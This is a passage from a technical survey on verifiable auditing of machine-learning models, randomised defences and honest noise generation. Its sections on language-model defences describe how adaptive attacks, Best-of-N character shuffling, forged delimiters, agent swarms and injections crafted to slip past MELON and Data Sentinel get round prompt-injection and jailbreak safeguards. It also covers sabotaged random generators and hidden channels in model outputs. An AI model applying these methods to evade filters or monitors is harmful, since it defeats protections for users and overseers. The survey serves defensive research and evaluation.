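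The proofs are practical for small models. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) combines commitments, coin tossing and zero-knowledge proofs to audit a model's fairness before its release. For an XGBoost model with 100 small trees, audited on 10,000 cases, the proof took 42 seconds to produce and two seconds to check.

### Why test sets wear out

The provider receives the test cases in step 2, so it knows them when it builds its next model. Reusing them would bring back the original problem. Mixing old cases with new ones is also risky, because in the experiments, knowing a small part of the test set was enough to cause the problem.

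Auditors can gather fresh cases for every audit, but this is expensive if experts have to label them. They can also audit the model on real customers' requests, but customers then use the model before anyone has certified it. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for auditing models already in use. Each customer gets a short receipt that ties a prediction to the model and its training data. If the customer later complains, the parties examine the decision with secure multi-party computation, which keeps their data private, and the receipt stops them from substituting a different model or dataset.

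The remaining option is to hide the test set from the provider during the audit itself. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) reports the overhead of doing this for Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Secure multi-party computation took 12.3 seconds per test item, compared with 0.053 seconds for an ordinary run, and the two sides exchanged 199 terabytes of data for 5,153 items. Running the test inside an enclave slowed it by only about 1%, but both sides had to trust the hardware.

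Developers of large models have begun to accept hidden tests. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes one that Google's staff helped to run. The prompts came from unpublished sets reserved by Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks. Hidden test sets stay useful longer than public ones, but they eventually become less useful too, because a provider that learns its score after every attempt can keep the changes that raise it.

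### Who draws the test set

In commit-sample-prove, the auditor draws the test set. Luck and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the protocol, but outsiders can't check whether it does. An auditor who wanted to help the provider could choose easy cases, or send the test set to the provider before the provider commits, and the certificate would look the same.

TRUCE audits a private benchmark instead of a model. The benchmark's owner commits to every item, and an auditor picks 100 at random for the owner to open. If fewer than 95% of the items were good, the chance of all 100 passing would be below 0.006. The owner must also show that it later tests models on the same committed items, since it could otherwise show the auditor good questions and test models on poor ones. Karamuk and colleagues point out that the auditor makes the random choice in private, so third parties can't repeat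 it. Their own protocol, NoCherry, uses a public beacon for this reason.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies the same idea to testing a model. The parties first fix the model, the scoring rules and a public program that turns random numbers into test cases. The random numbers come from a lottery result or beacon value that is published later. Anyone can then run the program and get the same test set, so neither the auditor nor the provider could have chosen it.

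A public test set also lets many auditors share the work. For example, the provider runs its model on all 10,000 cases and publishes each result. An auditor then secretly picks some of them at random to recheck. If the claimed error rate is wrong by two percentage points, at least 200 of the published results must be false, and 228 random checks have only about a 1% chance of missing all of them. Every auditor needs fresh random numbers for these checks.

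The same test set can be used for several criteria if the parties fix them all before the draw. Under Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the total risk below 0.001 at a margin of 0.02 requires about 13,250 cases for 20 criteria, compared with about 9,500 for one. If the provider could choose the criteria afterwards, it would report those on which its model happened to do well.

Some criteria, such as whether an answer is harmful, depend on human judgement, so the provider's graders may disagree with the auditor's. The method of Couteau and colleagues requires the error rate that the audit should accept and the one it should reject to differ by more than twice the average disagreement. If the graders disagree on 5% of answers, the audit can't reliably distinguish error rates less than ten percentage points apart, however many cases it uses.

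Couteau and colleagues assume that the model doesn't change after the draw. In practice, the provider would have to commit to the model and prove that its answers come from that model, as in commit-sample-prove. Couteau and colleagues have not reported an implementation.

### Generated cases and real ones

A program that generates test cases can replace an overused test set using only a new beacon value. But the certificate then applies to the generated cases, which may differ from the cases the model is used on. Couteau and colleagues measure this difference by the total variation distance, the largest gap in any event's probability between generated and real cases. If the distance is 0.03, a certificate for at most 9% errors on generated cases guarantees at most 12% on real ones.

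The guarantee weakens much faster for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the generated cases, a distance of 0.03 could change its error rate by up to 30 percentage points, because all of the difference could fall within that group. Generators also tend to represent minorities poorly. The audit doesn't measure the distance, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the generated cases are realistic.

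Real cases avoid this problem, but a beacon can't produce them. Someone has to collect a pool of cases, commit to it and keep it from the provider. Once the provider has committed to its model, the beacon can select cases from the pool. Couteau and colleagues prove that help from the provider can't substantially reduce the number of real cases an auditor must collect, unless the error rate is close to 0% or 100%, though it can reduce how many of those cases the auditor has to evaluate.

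Even with a perfect draw, the test measures only average behaviour in one population at one time. If the insurer starts selling policies in another country, its old certificate does not cover the new customers' claims. Random tests also tend to miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 contains such an input only about 1% of the time, and an attacker who knows the input can use it whenever they like. Any change to the model requires a new audit.

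### Certificates of private training

Commit-sample-prove doesn't repair certificates for differential privacy, a property of training that limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Training programs usually provide it by adding random noise. Luck and colleagues examined Confidential-DPproof, a scheme in which the provider proves in zero knowledge that it followed such a program on its committed data.

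The provider can weaken a person's privacy protection by including their record several times. In the simplest version of differential privacy, a parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 1, the limit is a factor of about 2.7. If someone's record appears ten times, the limit for that person is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is practically no protection. The proof is still correct, because the provider ran the program as promised and the guarantee holds for each copy. Proving that the noise was random wouldn't restore the protection.

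A fresh test set can't fix this, because the certificate concerns the training data, which the provider has to choose. An auditor could test privacy directly by trying to tell whether particular records were in the training data, but this often takes a lot of computation.

Other certification schemes assume that the data is genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which the provider freely chooses or forges its committed dataset, and leaves it to trusted sources or additional proofs to show that the data is authentic. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their record with a personal key. The provider would then prove that every training record carries a valid signature from a different person. They have not worked out an efficient version or proved that it stops other kinds of forged data.

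*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* presents a related method that lets a bank prove that each training record belongs to an authorised dataset without revealing the record. This keeps out invented records, but a membership check alone would accept the same authorised record twice. To support a privacy certificate, the bank would also have to prove that no person's record appears more than once.

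## Randomised defences against attacks on a running model

An attacker can search for the rare failures that random tests miss. Against image classifiers, attackers look for adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the model give a wrong answer. Against language models, they look for jailbreaks, which make the model produce content its developer has forbidden. They also use prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email that the model reads for someone else.

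Attackers can more easily find an input that defeats a model if the model always responds to the same input in the same way. Defenders have therefore tried making part of the processing random and keeping the random choices secret.

### What defenders randomise

Some defences change the input at random before the model processes it. One that resizes and pads each picture came second in a 2017 competition for defending image classifiers, according to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022). DiffPure adds random noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, which should also remove the attacker's changes.

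Randomised smoothing adds different noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. *SmoothLLM* (2023) applies this idea to language models by changing random characters in several copies of a prompt. It targets jailbreaks that add a computer-optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Inserting 10% more random characters into such a string, or overwriting a patch of the same size, reduced the attack's success rate below 1%.

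A defender can also train several models or filters and pick one at random for each input.

For language models, the random element can be a delimiter, a marker that separates the developer's instructions from untrusted text. An attacker who knows the closing marker can type it to make the rest of their text look like instructions. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) therefore draws the markers from a pool. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) generates new ones for every request, because an attacker might get the model to repeat a marker and then reuse it.

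### Attacking the average

Suppose an AI company has three filters and picks one at random to check each request. A harmful prompt that only one filter misses gets through a third of the time, and a prompt that all three miss always gets through. An attacker who has copies of the filters can search for a prompt that gets past as many of them as possible, even without knowing which one the company will pick.

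If the defender picks option *i* with probability α*ᵢ*, an input's chance of success is the sum of α*ᵢ* over the options it defeats. The attacker chooses the input that maximises this sum, which doesn't depend on which option is drawn. Random airport patrols help because they can cover every important target some of the time, whereas some harmful prompts may get past every filter. Running all three filters on every request would stop at least as many prompts, so picking one at random mainly saves money.

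Attackers on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel affects the model's answer. Random transformations give a different gradient each time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how to get around this with a method called Expectation over Transformation. If *f* is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, *x* the picture and *t* a random transformation, then

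∇E[*f*(*t*(*x*))] = E[∇*f*(*t*(*x*))].

The attacker therefore draws some transformations of their own, computes the gradient for each and follows the average gradient. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that ten samples per step were enough to remove the benefit of random transformations for a model that labels each part of a picture.

Weak attacks have made some random defences look better than they were. Models protected by a defence called Barrage of Random Transforms were reportedly 24 times as accurate under attack as models given adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures. But the attack used to test the defence only approximated the gradients of its transformations. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* found that this approximation was ineffective, so the test overstated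 the defence's strength.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any deterministic defence, some mixture of classifiers offers a better worst-case guarantee. It also describes a way to train such a mixture and reports accuracy under attack about 15 percentage points higher than that of a single adversarially trained model, but *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that this gain came from a flaw in the attack used to test it.

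The attack followed the average gradient of the models. If one model fails when a picture moves left and the other when it moves right, the two gradients can cancel out and the attack fails, even though moving the picture left would fool the first model and so succeed half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack works through the models one at a time and keeps a change if it doesn't raise the average accuracy. Against this attack, the mixture did worse than the single model. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only establishes that a better mixture exists.

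### The cost of another try

Randomness also gives the attacker a new chance with each try. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. If the defence makes a fresh draw for every try and handles the input correctly with probability *p* each time, it handles all *N* tries correctly with probability *p*^*N*. With *p* = 0.95, this falls to about 0.36 after 20 tries, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures.

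If the defender makes the random choices once and keeps them, each input gets the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating an input. Averaged over the possible random choices, this version is right on the first try as often as one that makes new choices for each query.

The figure of 0.36 holds only if every input has the same *p*. If a random defence always handles 95% of inputs correctly and always fails on the rest, repeating an input doesn't help the attacker. An average of 0.95 can therefore leave anywhere from 36% to 95% of inputs safe after 20 tries. In tests of randomised smoothing on small photographs, the random version was less robust to repeats than the fixed one at every setting, even with 100 noisy copies per vote.

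Lucas and colleagues also compared random and fixed versions under gradient attacks. For randomised smoothing, the two were about equally robust once five noisy copies voted, so the protection came from the voting. For DiffPure, the difference was larger:

| Noise in DiffPure | Attacked pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 67% |
| Two patterns in turn | 83% |
| Fully random | 88% |

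Using three noise patterns in turn worked as well as fully random noise. Most of the protection therefore comes from removing the noise, although varying it adds as much as 21 percentage points against this attack. Part of that gain could be false, because changing noise can also misdirect the attack's search. Retries could also erase the gain. If every picture had *p* = 0.88, the random version would fall below 67% on the fourth try.

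Language models have this problem even without a random defence, because they usually choose their words at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received each harmful request several times, unchanged. Every request eventually got an answer without a refusal phrase, but only 50% counted as successes when another model graded the answers. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), generating ten answers instead of one raised measured attack success by 12 to 30 percentage points. Grading models can also be random, so some of this increase may come from giving the grader more chances to make a mistake.

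### Where hidden randomness helps

The gradient attacks assume that the attacker has a copy of the model. An outsider who can only send inputs has to learn from the model's answers, which is harder when the answers are random. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against such attackers. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) found that random feedback from a detector reduced a prober's effective attack rate by 22.9% on average.

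In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) use secret random choices as a kind of key. Their classifier combines *M* simple models. For each model, they flip a coin for every class of picture to put it in group +1 or group −1, then train the model to tell the two groups apart. This gives each class a secret code of *M* signs. The classifier returns the class whose code is closest to the models' answers, or abstains if even that code has too many mismatches.

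With 500 simple models, the codes of two classes differ in about 250 places. If the classifier abstains at 50 or more mismatches, an attacker has to change roughly 150 answers to turn one class into another. Shi and colleagues assume that any small change to a picture fails on at least some fraction δ of the random models that separate the two classes. An attacker who sends no queries then reaches a particular wrong class with probability at most

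exp(−2*M*(δ/2 − *r*)²),

where *r* is the share of mismatches at which the classifier abstains. For *M* = 500, *r* = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, this is about 0.00005.

The assumption held for most pairs of classes in a standard set of photographs, but many pictures were easy to alter so that they were classified as frogs. The theorem also covers queries, provided the attacker sends them all before seeing any answer, but this part of the proof has a gap. The proof treats the models' answers to a query as unrelated to the secret codes, although the answers for a cat picture should be close to the cat code. In the example, if each model errs on a picture 10% of the time, the chance that a single model's answer decides whether the classifier abstains is about 6%, but the proof puts it below 2⁻²⁶⁰. Queries can therefore reveal more about the secret than the theorem allows.

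Shi and colleagues also tested the classifier against an attacker who adapted over ten rounds of queries, and it held up well when it abstained readily. They excluded attacks that use tens of thousands of adaptive queries.

### Tying the draw to the input

Shi and colleagues' coin flips happen once, when the defender builds the classifier, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting a picture. A defence that needs a different choice for each input can get the same stability from a pseudorandom function *F*. The company computes

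draw = *F*(*k*, tag, input),

where *k* is a key derived from a committed secret and a beacon value. The draw can determine the noise, the filter, the delimiters and even the random numbers that the model uses to choose words. As long as the key stays the same, the same input gets the same draw, so 20 identical tries have the same chance of success as one.

The 5% check uses the request's number instead of its content so that each repeat of a request gets a fresh draw, which gives the company another chance to catch the attacker. But fresh draws help the attacker when the draw decides whether a harmful request gets through.

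Input-bound draws have a drawback: a prompt that gets through once will get through every time, and the attacker can pass it on. The company could include the account number in the input, but then someone with 20 accounts gets 20 draws. Changing the key every day also gives the attacker a new draw every day. A verifiable random function avoids these daily draws because the company can keep its key for months.

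### What a small edit restores

The attacker can get a fresh draw by adding a space to the prompt. *OnePath* (2024), a scheme for private computation in the cloud, points out that a pseudorandom function's outputs look completely unrelated even when the inputs differ by a single bit. If the attacker tries twenty versions that differ only in their spacing, the chance that the defence stops them all falls back to 0.36.

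The database system Diffix had a similar weakness. It answered questions such as how many people in a database were 37 and lived in a certain area, and added random noise to the answers to protect individuals. If it added new noise each time a question was repeated, an analyst could average the noise away, because the average of *n* independent samples has only 1/√*n* of the original spread. Diffix therefore computed the noise from a salted hash of each condition in the question. For one part of the noise, it combined this hash with the identities of the people who matched.

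Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, got fresh noise by adding dummy conditions that barely changed the query. On four real datasets, they inferred a private attribute for at least 93% of people, with 93% to 97% accuracy and a median of 304 queries per person. A version that used at most 32 queries was 91.7% accurate but worked on only 55% of people.

A later version of the system, *Diffix Elm* (2022), limits how analysts can phrase a question and adds a layer of noise that depends on the people in the answer. This layer stays the same when an analyst rewords the question, although the other layer changes.

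Prompts are harder to protect, because no program can reliably detect when two of them are requests for the same thing. The company can normalise each prompt before computing the draw, for example by removing extra spaces and converting capitals to lower case, but attackers can still reword it.

| What the draw depends on, besides the key | Exact repeat | Small edit | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
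| Request number | New draw | New draw | Send the same prompt again |
| Exact input | Same draw | New draw | Add a space |
| Normalised input | Same draw | Same draw if normalising removes the edit | Reword the prompt |
| Account number | Same draw | Same draw | Study that one draw, or open more accounts |

The Best-of-N jailbreaking attack makes such edits by randomly shuffling and capitalising characters until a version works. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), it succeeded on 91% of harmful requests to Llama2-7B within 1,200 versions and on 98% within 3,600. A new training method reduced the success rate to 14%, even with 7,200 versions. Making each attempt less likely to succeed is therefore more useful than preventing exact repeats. But to have a 90% chance of stopping all 7,200 attempts, if they are independent, a filter has to stop each one with a probability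 of 99.9985%.

### Attacks on language-model defences since October 2025

Real attackers also learn from their failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with over 500 human participants. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks raised them above 90% for most of the 12.

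Two of the defences depended on a secret that the attacks did not have to guess. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key. The attackers wrote text that presented their own task as a clarification of the original one. The detector still repeated the key, and the main model carried out the attackers' task.

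MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same actions in both runs, MELON concludes that injected instructions caused them. An automated search that used no information about the defence succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B. Success rose to 95% when the attacker knew exactly how MELON works and used injections that told the model to ignore them if it was writing a summary. Keeping MELON's workings secret therefore reduced the success rate by at most 19 percentage points.

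Delimiters are similarly limited, because an attack can succeed without forging them. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in over 95% of cases against Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text with special delimiters. The successful texts gave the model a plausible reason to act, such as a registration step that had to come first. A random 128-bit delimiter would be practically impossible to forge, but it wouldn't stop attacks like these. Spotlighting cut attack success from 75% to 47% with GPT-5 Mini, but only from 100% to 99% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

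Attackers who want to forge a delimiter may not need an exact copy. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), injected delimiters fooled undefended models in 31% to 43% of cases for JSON, a common data format, and in 33% to 100% for web pages. *LTBD* (2026) trains a model to recognise special delimiters, so they don't need to be secret. Attackers who knew all four delimiters and forged them did almost no better than with an ordinary injection. But the model's training included the five forgery patterns used in the test, so a new pattern might work better.

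Majority voting has a different weakness, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SecInfer*: an injected prompt pushes all the answers in the same direction. If each of five answers is independently wrong with probability 0.3, the majority is wrong only 16% of the time. If an injected prompt raises that probability to 0.8, the majority is wrong 94% of the time. SecInfer generates answers under randomly chosen system prompts and picks the one that best fits the user's task, so it can succeed even if four of the five answers follow the attacker. It withstood six attacks that its designers adapted to target it.

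How well a defence seems to work depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Nasr and colleagues compared their search with human attackers on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one human succeeded on each. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tried to extract secrets from a model whose developer had told it to treat marked text as data. Marking the text with fixed delimiters held for 83 rounds of ten attacks and failed in the 84th.

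Deep and colleagues counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks on a deterministic filter that blocks answers containing pieces of the secret instructions. However, they counted a leak only if the secret or part of the instructions appeared word for word, which is almost exactly what the filter checks for. An answer that spelled the secret backwards would have passed the filter without counting as a leak.

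In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, let 16 cooperating AI agents search for prompt injections. The goal in each of 100 scenarios was to make the target model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the success rates were:

| Target model | Success within 150 queries | Success within 320 queries |
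|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's additional safeguards for the Gemini models, so these rates describe the models alone.

If each query against Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, a 13% success rate after 150 queries would imply at most 26% after 320. The actual rate was 34%, which suggests that the agents learned as they went, although with only 100 scenarios chance could explain part of the difference. The formula *p*^*N* may therefore overstate how long a defence will last. The attacker's strength also matters, since no attack on Gemini 4 Argon by Gemini 3.8 Flash or an older Flash model succeeded within 150 queries.

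### What a commitment adds

Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes a company's AI assistant forward a customer's files. The company says its random draw happened to select the weakest of its three filters. Without a commitment, the customer can't tell whether this is true or whether the company always used that filter because it was the cheapest.

The customer can recompute the draw, as in the 5% check, if the company committed in advance to its filters, their probabilities, the rule for normalising inputs and the secret behind the key. To show that the chosen filter ran, the company also needs a proof of the computation or a rerun, as in the inference audits. For defences that add noise, the company must also prove that the noise had the promised distribution.

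The commitment also keeps the company from choosing an easy draw for a particular customer after seeing the request. Dbouk and Shanbhag's definition of a random mixture assumes that the choice of model is independent of the input. A committed key ensures this independence in practice, unless an insider who has the key tests different wordings offline until one draws the weak filter. Opening the commitment would not reveal this, because the draw would still have followed the rules.

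The commitment changes little for outside attackers, who can already simulate the defence with their own keys and look for an input that works for most of those keys.

Evaluators benefit more, because fixed draws let them reproduce a failure exactly. Lucas and colleagues recommend that designers of random defences also provide a deterministic version, so that testers can systematically search small regions around an input. On one deterministic defence, a single gradient search found 63% of the vulnerable pictures that any of their methods found, while a systematic search found 95%.

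A customer can verify every step of a defence that is still weak. If a company had committed to MELON and run it exactly as promised, an attacker who knew the design could still have succeeded 95% of the time. To measure a defence's strength, capable testers have to attack it using a stated number of queries. The commitment can then show that customers get the same defence the testers attacked.

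## Proving that noise was drawn honestly

A company that adds random noise as a defence can commit to its method and still use the wrong noise. If the random values are biased, a robustness test can greatly overstate the model's robustness. If an outsider can predict them, the noise doesn't protect people's privacy. Whoever supplies the random numbers, be it the company, a cloud provider or the maintainer of a software library, can cause these problems without changing the model.

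### The certified radius

Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer, can also provide a guarantee. For each picture it gives a certified radius, and no change smaller than this can alter the smoothed answer. The noise comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each pixel value. If the model gives the most common answer for a share *p*A of noisy copies and the runner-up for a share *p*B, the radius is

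*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed value has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.25, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. The radius is a distance between pictures, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

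The true shares are unknown, so the tester estimates them. A typical test uses 10,000 noisy copies and replaces *p*A with a lower bound that has at most a 0.001 chance of being too high. If 9,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.89 and the radius is 0.31. If all 10,000 agree, the bound is 0.9993 and the radius is 0.80, the largest this test can certify.

The formula holds only for normal noise. Suppose a model answers "cat" whenever a picture's average brightness is above some threshold, and a darkening of size 0.1 is enough to cross it. With honest noise, about 66% of the noisy copies stay above the threshold, and the formula gives the correct radius of 0.1. If someone makes every negative noise value positive, every copy is brighter than the original and all 10,000 get the answer "cat". The certified radius then rises to 0.80, although an attacker can still change the answer with a darkening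 of size 0.1.

### One altered bit in 64

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, hid this attack in PCG64, the default generator of the Python library NumPy. PCG64 produces 64-bit numbers, and one bit of each number determines whether the resulting noise value is positive or negative. The altered generator changes that bit for some or all negative values and leaves the other 63 bits unchanged.

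On 500 small photographs, making all the noise positive raised the certified radius up to 81-fold. Since no radius in this test can exceed 0.80, the photograph with the largest increase had an honest radius of at most 0.01. The radius changed much less for most photographs, but it more than doubled for 18% of the 500. According to earlier measurements that Dahiya and colleagues cite, an attacker allowed to make changes of up to twice the honest radius has a 53% chance of finding one that works.

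NIST publishes 15 statistical tests for random-number generators. The 81-fold version failed four of them every time on streams of a million bits. A milder version that makes only some of the negative values positive reached a factor of 18, and a variant that pulls the noise towards zero reached a factor of 6. Dahiya and colleagues showed these two passing at short lengths. At a million bits, three of the tests detected every altered generator. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for these three tests, but the pass rates fell significantly only above 100,000 bits.

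Small changes are easier to detect in longer sequences of bits. One of the tests counts ones and zeros. If one number in ten has a single bit changed from one to zero, the share of ones falls from 50% to 49.84%. In 100,000 bits, chance alone typically moves the share by 0.16 percentage points, so the change is hard to see. In a million bits, chance typically moves it by only 0.05 points.

Testing the finished noise is more effective, but not foolproof. With 5,000 values, a standard normality test clearly rejected the 18-fold version, but the 6-fold version passed at NIST's usual threshold.

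The attacker needs access to the victim's random-number software, which is a lot to assume, but there is a precedent in cryptography. The NSA pushed a backdoored generator into a standard, and the security company RSA made it the default in its BSAFE library.

### Weak seeds in machine-learning software

Some random number generators are insecure even when nobody has sabotaged them. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveyed 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries and found no common practice for choosing seeds.

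| Software | Default seed | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | The fixed text "global_seed" | Anyone can reproduce the random numbers |
| Keras inside TensorFlow | A number from 1 to a billion | An attacker can try them all |
| TensorFlow Privacy, for noise on combined results | The system time | An attacker can narrow down the time |
| JAX | None, the user has to supply one | Security depends on the user |

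The third case matters in federated learning, where participants train a model on their own data and send only updates to a server. The server adds noise to the combined update so that nobody can work out a participant's data from it. A malicious participant who knows when the server started to within ten seconds has only ten million possible seeds to try at microsecond precision. The participant can do this on an ordinary computer and then subtract the noise.

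Of the privacy libraries in the survey, only Opacus and Diffprivlib offer cryptographically secure random numbers, and Opacus does not use them by default because generating them is slower. An audit may not reveal which kind of generator a program uses. DeltaSiege, a tool that looks for privacy violations in a program's outputs, reported about as many violations with a secure generator as with an insecure one.

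Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard to fix such problems without changing the libraries. It first analyses a library's source code to find every function that depends on random numbers, then replaces these functions in memory when the user's program runs. In its static mode, it supplies a seed from the operating system wherever the program gives none, and a cryptographically secure generator wherever the noise protects privacy. This raised the time for one pass through the training data from 15 to 22 seconds in an ordinary run, and by 16.5% in a run with privacy protection.

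The dynamic mode also tests the random numbers while the program runs. With privacy protection, one pass took 571 seconds instead of 55. It took 108 seconds if RNGGuard tested only every tenth sequence, in parallel with the training. Each test uses 100 values and gives a warning if an honest source would produce a result that bad less than 1% of the time. A test this small can detect the wrong type of distribution, but a source that made a tenth of its values positive instead of negative would usually pass any single test.

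### Replaying the noise from a committed seed

RNGGuard helps people who want to secure their own programs, but a company that wants to inflate its robustness figures can switch it off. Outsiders therefore need a way to check the noise themselves.

If the noise may become public after the test, the company can publish its generator and commit to a seed beforehand. It must also publish the number format and the method that turns the generator's output into normally distributed noise. The seed alone is not enough because PyTorch, for example, uses different generators on CPUs and GPUs. Once the company reveals the seed, a verifier recomputes the noise and compares it value by value.

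This exposes any departure from the specified stream. If the company altered one value in ten, the verifier would have to check about ten values on average to find an altered one, whereas the statistical tests needed more than 100,000 bits. The verifier has to use independent software, since a compromised library would reproduce the altered noise. To confirm the radius, the verifier must also rerun the model on the noisy copies, or on a random sample of them.

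Replaying the noise does not reveal a flaw in the specification. If the published method makes all noise positive, everyone who replays it will get the same misleading noise. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a subtler example in which the noise comes from the usual normal generator. The model takes a single number *x* and returns 1 if (*x* − *a*) + *a* = *x*, where *a* is 210/255, and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, the equality always holds. On a computer, rounding makes it hold for almost every noisy copy of *a* but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The smoothed model therefore returns 1 at *a* and 0 at 0. The certified radius at *a* is 1.26, yet the output changes at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

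A company could use this trick on a test set it knows. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for which all 1,000 test pictures had a certified radius of 3, although a change of size 1 or less could fool it on every one. They also designed a version of smoothing that avoids the problem and runs almost as fast on images. On ordinary classifiers it gave nearly the same radii as the usual method, so the danger comes mainly from models built to exploit rounding.

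A company can also try many seeds and commit to the most favourable one. This barely increases the certified radius. If 90% of noisy copies agree when the noise is drawn honestly, picking the best of 1,000 seeds raises the radius from 0.31 to only about 0.32, because an average over 10,000 copies hardly depends on the seed. But the error guarantee no longer holds. If each seed has a one in 1,000 chance of giving too large a radius, at least one of 1,000 seeds will do so with probability 0.63. Mixing into the seed a beacon value that appears after the commitment prevents this.

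Language models pick each word with a random value, so they too need seeds that the operator can't choose or retry. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that chosen values can steer a model's output without changing its probabilities. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) warns that outputs can carry hidden information.

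### Noise that has to stay secret

Some noise can never become public. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease. Someone who knows the diagnoses of all patients but one could work out the last patient's diagnosis from the exact number, so the hospital adds noise. If the hospital later revealed the seed used to generate the noise, anyone could subtract the noise and recover the exact number.

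Differential privacy sets the standard for such noise. A random procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Here ε limits the effect of one record, as in the certificates for private training, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

Secret noise also lets a dishonest publisher change results and blame the noise. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, give the example of a vote on the best pizza topping, where an organiser who prefers pineapple could alter the totals this way. A publisher could also add too little noise and expose people's data.

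Outsiders can't run a program and tell from its outputs whether it drew its noise honestly. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a backdoored training program. The program behaves like a private one unless a certain part of the dataset contains a valid digital signature, in which case it reveals the data. Only the holder of the secret signing key can produce one, so an auditor without the key will never trigger the backdoor. The verifier therefore needs evidence of how the program produced its result.

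### Tossing coins that nobody else can see

Biswas and Cormode let the publisher and the verifier create the noise together. It is the number of heads in a long series of fair coin tosses, minus the average. They use Pedersen commitments, which anyone can add up without opening them. A Pedersen commitment to *x* with salt *r* is *g*^*x* · *h*^*r*, where *g* and *h* are fixed public elements of a group. Multiplying two commitments adds their contents:

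(*g*^*x*₁ · *h*^*r*₁) · (*g*^*x*₂ · *h*^*r*₂) = *g*^(*x*₁ + *x*₂) · *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂).

For the hospital, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the procedure needs 2,372 coins.

1. The hospital commits to the true count and to 2,372 secret bits. For each bit, it gives a zero-knowledge proof that the commitment contains 0 or 1. Without these proofs, it could hide the number 500 in place of a bit and shift the result.
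2. The hospital and the verifier then toss 2,372 public coins with a commit-and-reveal protocol.
3. Wherever the public coin is 1, the secret bit flips. Anyone can update the commitment, because dividing *g* by a commitment to *x* gives a commitment to 1 − *x*.
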